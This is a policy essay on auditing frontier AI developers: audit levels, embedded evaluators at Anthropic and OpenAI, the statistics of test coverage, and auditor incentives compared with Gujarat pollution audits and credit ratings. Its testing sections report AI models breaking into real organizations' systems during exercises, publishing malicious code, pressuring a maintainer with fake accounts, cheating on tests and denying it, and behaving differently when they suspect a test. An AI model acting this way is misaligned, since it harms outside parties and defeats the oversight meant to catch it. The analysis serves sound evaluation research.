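A developer might say that it tested its model for hacking skills and found little. In a level 1 audit, the auditors run their own tests but mostly accept the company's description of how it trained the model and made its decisions. In a level 2 audit, they rerun a sample of the company's tests to check whether it did what it described. They also compare the statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the model on sale, in case the company gave them a less dangerous one. They read the release checklist and ask staff in several departments whether they use it.

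Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally because it was the highest level anyone had achieved by January 2026, so other developers could be expected to reach it too. They want level 2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. They think the higher cost of more assurance is justified where a mistaken audit would do more damage or where the company has strong incentives to cut corners. Both conditions plausibly hold for companies leading a race to develop AI. The researchers expected level 2 to become practical by early to mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and ways of protecting trade secrets.

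Audits at levels 1 and 2 can catch honest mistakes, but Brundage and colleagues warn that they are less likely to catch fraud. So the audits that are feasible now work best on developers who are trying to tell the truth. This seriously limits how far private audits can replace public powers, because some of those powers exist to deal with companies that lie.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

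On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much closer arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, partly because AI was beginning to build the next generation of AI. To let outsiders verify any slowdown, each frontier company would give a team of "embedded" evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trained them. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this arrangement and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

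Anthropic has already published hundreds of pages about its models. But *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes an essay in which the company says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An embedded evaluator can also read the material that the company leaves out.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

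Edwards's warning about cultural capture was aimed at this proposal, and Chiodo shares the worry. He describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday nights, and then find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. The objection is strong, but it is hard to reconcile with his insistence that auditors need people more than documents, because the conversations that teach auditors the most also build friendships. Moving evaluators to a different company every few months might help, but they would have to learn their way around each time.

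The sharper dispute is about redaction. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thinks that a company which reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one." The same information can be both proprietary and unfavorable. Suppose an evaluator learns exactly how a developer has doubled the speed of its research. That would interest both rivals and people worried that research is moving too fast. The company could redact it in good faith to keep it from rivals, but the public wouldn't see it either.

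Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work in the first trial of this arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Anthropic gave up any veto over publication and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

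Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in the assessment. The conclusions became public, as Amodei had promised, and readers know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what that evidence shows.

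Even so, access to the unredacted record let METR check a public claim that outside readers could not. In a public report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but it was more reassuring than the full report.

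Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verifying and auditing require claims that someone can cleanly check, and that companies rarely make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Strangers can rely on an accountant's signature on a company's accounts because accountants broadly agree on the rules. An AI evaluator's conclusion is closer to an expert's opinion, so other experts need to see the evidence behind it to challenge it properly. In support of this argument, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

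OpenAI has been more cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged employee-level access on September 12, but the pilot the company announced on November 16 "appears much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organizations. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful results) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months there studying whether models try to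 subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. The fourth, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's assignment has some features of level 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It lasts for months, and the team can see training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models. But OpenAI selects the material to fit each assignment, so an evaluator who notices something odd in another department has no general right to follow it up, whereas an employee on a risk team might be able to.

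The most unusual terms cover interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's account of them. If an engineer tells the evaluators that a monitoring system was off for a week, they cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, they may say so and explain how that limits their conclusions. The rule protects the company against gossip and misunderstanding. It also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that Chiodo values most, and an engineer's remark about something that left no trace in the logs may never reach the public. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, including of evidence behind a conclusion, but again not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

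Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose to run it, but he thinks it does not meet Altman's pledge. Based on the published terms, that seems right. The pilot also illustrates a weakness of voluntary access, since the company that makes the promise decides afterwards what it meant.

### The supply of evaluators

Few organizations can do this work, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, and developers often use the same ones. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. An evaluator that sees several developers can compare them and spread good practice, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit. But if METR has a blind spot, it affects the evaluation of two leading developers.

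The teams are also small. Chiodo argues that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because any role without one goes unchecked. Six people can't do that at a company that trains models, builds safeguards, runs data centers and guards secrets. They have to choose what to examine, and problems elsewhere in the company will probably stay hidden. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in subcontractors for the skills it lacks, but it would still have to find them.

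Funding is becoming less of a constraint on outside evaluation. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). However, having a developer fund its own examiners raises a question about their independence.

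Experienced evaluators are harder to find than money. People who can spot a subtle fault in a training run can usually also do the training, and Krywko notes that they can earn far more elsewhere than as auditors. Accenture can hire more consultants quickly, but consultants who know how businesses use AI may not know how a model might hide an ability from a test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Developers can also bid for whole organizations. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

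## Which defects testing catches and which it misses

Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 tests on a model and the model passes them all. It may still fail in real use, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often. Let *p* be the chance that the model fails any one test. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians conventionally disregard luck rarer than 1 in 20, so the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open is the value of *p* for which

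(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests can't establish that.

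| Clean tests in a row | Highest failure rate still open | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Whether 10,000 failures is too many depends on how much harm each one does. A bank could tolerate 10,000 messages that misstate a small fee, but nobody would accept 10,000 cases of real help with attacking hospitals. If even one failure in 10 million uses would be too many, the evaluator would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show that the rate is lower.

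The tests also have to be independent. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and make 100 versions of each by changing the names and dates. If the model treats all the versions of a scenario alike, the evaluator has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same when someone is testing it. The bank's 500 old conversations came from customers writing to human staff, and people may well ask a machine for things they would never ask a bank clerk. If the model behaves differently under testing, the evaluator is like a police officer who counts speeding drivers from a marked car and gets a low number, which another month of counting won't correct. If either assumption fails, more tests of the same kind only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

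### From common errors to rare ones

Testing most easily catches frequent errors on familiar tasks. If a fault spoils 5% of replies, 100 tests will miss it less than 1% of the time. Buyers are good at this kind of testing because they know their own tasks.

Security weaknesses are harder to measure because attackers don't behave like average users. The bank's testers hijacked its agent with white text hidden in a disputed bill. Such a bill would hardly ever turn up in a random sample of customers' messages, so a million clean conversations could leave the weakness undiscovered until the first criminal tried it. The useful measure is whether someone looking for a weakness can find one, and how long it takes. A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt shows only that one team, with its particular skills and a limited number of days, found no way in. A good security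 test can therefore justify fixing a product, but it can't certify that no other weaknesses remain.

Tests miss rare failures mainly because they include too few conversations. A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of showing up in the bank's 500, and the bank would need roughly 30,000 for a 95% chance. Software can run that many short conversations cheaply, but a person or another program still has to judge the answers. If an automatic judge overlooks half of the failures, the bank needs twice as many conversations.

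Some behavior appears only when a model works alone for a long time. Testing for it takes a lot of computing. For example, 3,000 runs of 20 hours each would take 60,000 hours. The evaluator can run many at once but must then interpret 3,000 records, each of which may contain more than a thousand actions. A shorter test may end before the behavior appears. In one of the incidents described below, the model reached the internet at about its 30th action but did not publish its malicious software until about its 1,400th.

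Finally, an update or the surrounding software can introduce a defect that was absent during the evaluation. The 3,000 clean tests apply to one version, so strictly speaking there are none for the new version once the developer changes the model or a supplier changes the agent's tools, instructions or permissions. Rerunning old tests takes little effort and catches many such faults, as when the bank found that a new model had stopped asking for a second proof of identity. But these tests only check for faults their authors thought of, and an update can cause others.

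### What outside testers have found

Outsiders have found serious faults in frontier models. In spring 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in which it judged the problem largely fixed. That summer the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could combine with other tricks to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

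In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, checked five of them for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when the testers asked. A model that cheats can look more capable than it is, which can mislead anyone who relies on its test scores. A developer testing only its own models might have caught their cheating without learning that its competitors' models also cheated.

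Tests of ordinary length caught all of these faults because each was either common or easy for an expert to provoke. Two of the three discoveries came from public bodies, so they are better evidence of what skilled outsiders can do than of what a private market will supply.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover defects. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a batch that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company notified those affected and widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude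 reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out and found no further incidents as serious as the four. Without METR's review, Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident then.

### Four incidents that testing did not predict

In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of the four incidents. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which the company regularly runs before releasing a model. The same outside partner had built all the exercises involved. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because the partner had set up the environment incorrectly.

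In the earliest incident, in January, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 had no way to abandon its task and broke into outside systems. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model broke into nearby systems on the network, which belonged to unrelated organizations.

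Anthropic was most concerned about the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all apparently belonging to security firms that check new packages. One system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

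Earlier testing had given some warning. Anthropic had reported that one of its models went along with price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical, and that another had searched for users' login details without permission. So the company knew that its models sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task and sometimes interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, but it did not know how far they would go. It wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present."

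It would be natural to assume that this was a rare failure that only an enormous number of tests could have revealed. The evidence points the other way. When Anthropic later built an exercise with similar features, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. With a failure rate of 80%, three runs would miss the problem less than 1% of the time. Anthropic had never run such an exercise, in which some signs suggested a simulation, others suggested the real internet, and no permitted solution existed. The tests missed the problem because nobody had thought of the situation, and running the existing tests ten times as often would not have helped much. (Anthropic designed the new exercise knowing what had gone wrong, which is much easier than guessing in advance.)

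Anthropic has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took the harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. That is a clear improvement, but Anthropic is unsure how much it means. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

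The original incidents were also hard to interpret, even with full access. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that view. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% of its evidence as real. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the out-of-bounds actions about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from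 using that route.

The internal research model recognized a real company's name and stopped attacking, but this was probably luck. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. An auditor who had read only the original record might have praised the model's restraint.

AISI had a similar incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Unlike Anthropic's partner, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. AISI says the incident caused no real-world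 harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then studied the incident for AISI using simulated versions of the exercise. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5 but also appeared in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is only in a simulation. That seems right to me as a rule for interpreting tests, and Anthropic's July account illustrates the harm of ignoring it.

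### When the model may notice the test

If newer models behave better in these exercises, training may have made them more careful, or they may have become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement since Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement would protect outsiders only if the models had become more careful.

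Models now commonly recognize or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, is based on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs of one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave as it would have anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how often evaluation awareness changed the model's behavior.

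Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it thinks it may be in a test, and that it thinks this in a share *a* of tests but never in real use. Only a share 1 − *a* of the tests can then reveal a failure, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)). With 3,000 clean tests and *a* at 96%, only 120 tests count, and the bound is about 2.5%. That allows up to 250,000 failures in 10 million uses, instead of 10,000. If awareness doesn't affect behavior, the bound stays at 0.1%. The correct bound could lie anywhere between these figures, so evaluators need to know how much awareness changes the model's behavior, as well as how often it occurs.

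*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator examined the models' internal activity. In 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, the investigator found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model might become more cautious in a test, or more reckless because it thinks nothing is at stake, as Mythos 5's written reasoning suggested. Without knowing which, a buyer can't tell whether a test makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

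Models can also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In a study that Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. The user's identity was irrelevant to all of these tasks.

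On average the effects were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve the problems. It also graded 0.11 points out of 10 more harshly, but refused borderline requests about as often. The effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 points, and it gave substantive help with borderline requests 8.1 points more often. When the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticizing AI, it gave such help 13 points less often.

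Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. A quirk of one company's training is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

These shifts wouldn't overturn most test results. Two of the four tasks also measured what Claude said about itself, which may differ from what it would do. Still, the study is direct evidence that a model's behavior can depend on who is testing it. Zhong and colleagues point out that many evaluations use invented people and companies, so they could miss behavior that depends on a real person's identity.

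Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to notice when the user's identity affects its behavior. In the 24-model comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its reasoning records, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, even though their behavior still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

One response is to rely less on tests before release and more on monitoring models in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that pre-release testing remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control, and favors releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and authorizing them repeatedly. Monitoring examines real use, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic tests. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,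 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December post, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated." Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its incidents, but a monitor that reviewed the written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

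### Limits that come from the contract

A government tester would face most of these problems too, so it would be unfair to count them as special failings of private testing. Public ownership doesn't change the 3/*n* bound, give testers a list of situations nobody has thought of, stop a model from noticing a test, or make the test environment safe. UK AISI paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests after its incident, and *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs its tests.

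The terms a company sets for a tester's access also limit what testing can catch. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. An outside reviewer would ideally investigate this by testing the models. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on the report itself. The reviewers could therefore judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic could also veto their review or redact any of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

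METR had somewhat better access when it tested Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) used the model through a programming interface, received some information from Anthropic and concluded that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. For a broader view, METR refers readers to its later assessment from inside the company, which drew on much more internal information. METR could say more about Anthropic once the terms changed. Since METR did the earlier work unpaid, access rather than a fee limited what it could say.

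Short contracts limit the number of tests. Suppose an evaluator has six weeks and enough computing power for 20 runs at a time, each lasting 20 hours. It can complete about 1,000 runs, and if none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. In a full year, it could complete almost nine times as many runs and, if none failed, lower the bound to about 0.03%. A public tester could take a year, but developers release new models every two months or so, so the result would describe a model that most people had stopped using.

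Evaluators with a narrow scope miss defects even when they have plenty of time. The four incidents arose in long autonomous tasks, so an evaluator whose contract covered only the public chatbot could not have found what went wrong. A public tester with the legal power to choose its own scope could include such tasks, but one that depended on the developer's goodwill might be as limited as a private firm.

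The client may also choose what counts as a pass and which results anyone else sees. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time and its developer orders ten separate batches of 3,000 tests. Each batch has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the developer showed buyers only the clean batch, they would see a genuine result from a competent tester but couldn't tell that it was the best of ten. To prevent this, the contract would have to require the tester to disclose every batch.

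## What changes when the tested company pays the tester

A developer that wants to show buyers only the cleanest of ten test batches needs a tester that accepts those terms. Many testers would refuse, but those that do could lose this contract and the next one.

### When honesty pays

An evaluator has found a serious fault in a client's model, and the client would rather not read about it. The evaluator can report the fault or pass the model anyway. Let *V* be the value of the fees it expects from this client in future, and *q* the chance that a bad report loses the client. Honesty then costs the evaluator *q* × *V* on average. A false pass has a cost too. Let *d* be the chance that someone exposes it, and *L* what the evaluator would then lose in damages and departing clients. Counting only money, honest reporting pays when

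*d* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Suppose the future fees are worth $10 million and a bad report has a 50% chance of losing them. Reporting honestly that the model failed then costs the evaluator $5 million on average. A false pass has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator $40 million, so it costs $2 million on average. An evaluator that cared only about money would pass the model, because it would expect to be $3 million better off. Any one of three changes could reverse that.

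| Millions of dollars (invented) | Cost of honesty | Cost of a false pass | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | False pass |
| An outside body assigns evaluators at random | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.05 × 40 = 2 | Honesty |
| A second team rechecks some results | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.15 × 40 = 6 | Honesty |
| The evaluator faces greater liability | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.05 × 120 = 6 | Honesty |

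Random assignment lowers *q* because the client can no longer dismiss an evaluator it dislikes. *q* may not fall to zero, since a client could still lobby to have an evaluator removed from the list, but in this example anything under 20% is low enough. Rechecking raises *d*. If a second team repeats one audit in five and catches three-quarters of the false passes it rechecks, the chance of exposure is at least 15%. Liability raises *L*, but only up to the amount the evaluator can pay, and a small evaluator can be judgment-proof, as a developer can.

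Defenders of private auditing usually reply that auditors need a good reputation to keep their clients. That argument is stronger when an auditor has many clients. An evaluator with 100 clients worth $1 million each risks losing one of them by being honest, and the other 99 if it is caught lying. With *q* still at 0.5, honesty is more profitable once the chance of exposure passes about 0.5%. An evaluator with four clients worth $10 million each has only $30 million of other business to lose, so the chance of exposure has to pass about 17%. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so its evaluators look more like the second firm.

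The chance of exposure also depends on the fault, and the threat of exposure is weakest for the rare disasters that worry people most. If an evaluator wrongly tells the bank that its agent handles refunds well, the bank will find out within weeks. But if the evaluator wrongly passes a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and only the catastrophe would reveal the mistake, the expected loss from exposure is $40,000 a year.

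Many evaluators would report a fault even if doing so lost them money, but the developer chooses which evaluator to hire. Weil argues that a developer shopping among verifiers will find a lenient one, so competition pushes standards down. This can happen without any honest evaluator lowering its own standards, because the developer can give the work to someone else.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

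The best evidence on the effects of changing these terms comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile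 plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the state's two largest cities. For 240 of them nothing changed. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
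- Independent engineers remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the engineers' earned more. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the engineers also visited some of the 240 unchanged plants and found that auditors under the old system had often reported falsely. For airborne particles, auditors had put 7% of these plants over the legal limit, while the engineers put 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

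Under the new terms, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Several audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the same year, and they reported more pollution at plants that weren't paying them. Hiring better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of their particle readings still fell just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

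The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), almost entirely by polluting water less. Part of that drop came from a few extremely dirty plants, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up most had started far over the limits, and those were also the plants the regulator punished hardest.

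Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. An auditor known for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment, and a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no rechecks. One clue to the separate effects is that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, exactly when the bonus for accuracy began.

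The behavior of the firms that worked under both sets of terms suggests that choosing reputable testers is no substitute for fixing the terms they work on, and this probably applies to AI too. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over, because many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up their numbers, and there is no sign that the leading AI evaluators do that.

Smokestack emissions are also easier to recheck than an AI model's behavior. An engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar result. A second AI team could rerun 200 requests for help with network intrusion. But two honest teams might disagree about whether a model would try to undermine its developer, so a disagreement would not show that one of them had been lenient. Random assignment also requires many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the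 second. If only three or four evaluators can assess a frontier developer, each will soon return to the same developer no matter who assigns them, and will want to stay on good terms with it.

The biggest difference between the experiment and AI evaluation is that the plants faced a regulator that could punish them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants, so a truthful report could have serious consequences for a polluter. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive better information. An AI evaluator's truthful report may not reach any regulator with that power. The experiment therefore supports delegating testing to private auditors much more than it supports replacing the regulator. It also counts against some kinds of delegation, because the old system had a legal mandate, certified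 auditors and penalties, yet still produced false reports while plants hired their own auditors. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers, known as issuers, in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

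*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, a period in which S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' health can't explain the rise. S&P also raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for instance on bonds that probably brought in higher fees. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. That cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, so the effect, if it was bias, was modest.

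Bias may not explain all of the rise in ratings. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, points out that a contract with the issuer should help an agency obtain information that the public can't see. If issuers had good news that they could share only in confidence, ratings would become both higher and more accurate. Bonsall found that after the switch, agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors.

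The two findings are compatible, since a paying client may get gentler treatment and also tell the agency more. That disclosure matters a great deal for AI, because an evaluator that a developer distrusts will see little beyond the public product. But Bonsall could assess the benefit of disclosure because some bonds default, and after some years anyone can compare the ratings with the defaults that followed. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI, so if paid evaluators were both better informed and more lenient, outsiders would struggle to tell which effect was larger.

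Evidence from corporate bonds in the 1970s may also understate the bias to expect when AI companies pay their testers. Weil draws a parallel with the 2008 financial crisis, before which issuers shopped for whichever agency would rate their securities favorably. Many of those securities were new and complicated and had short track records, as frontier models do. Jiang and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage-backed securities whose results agree with their own.

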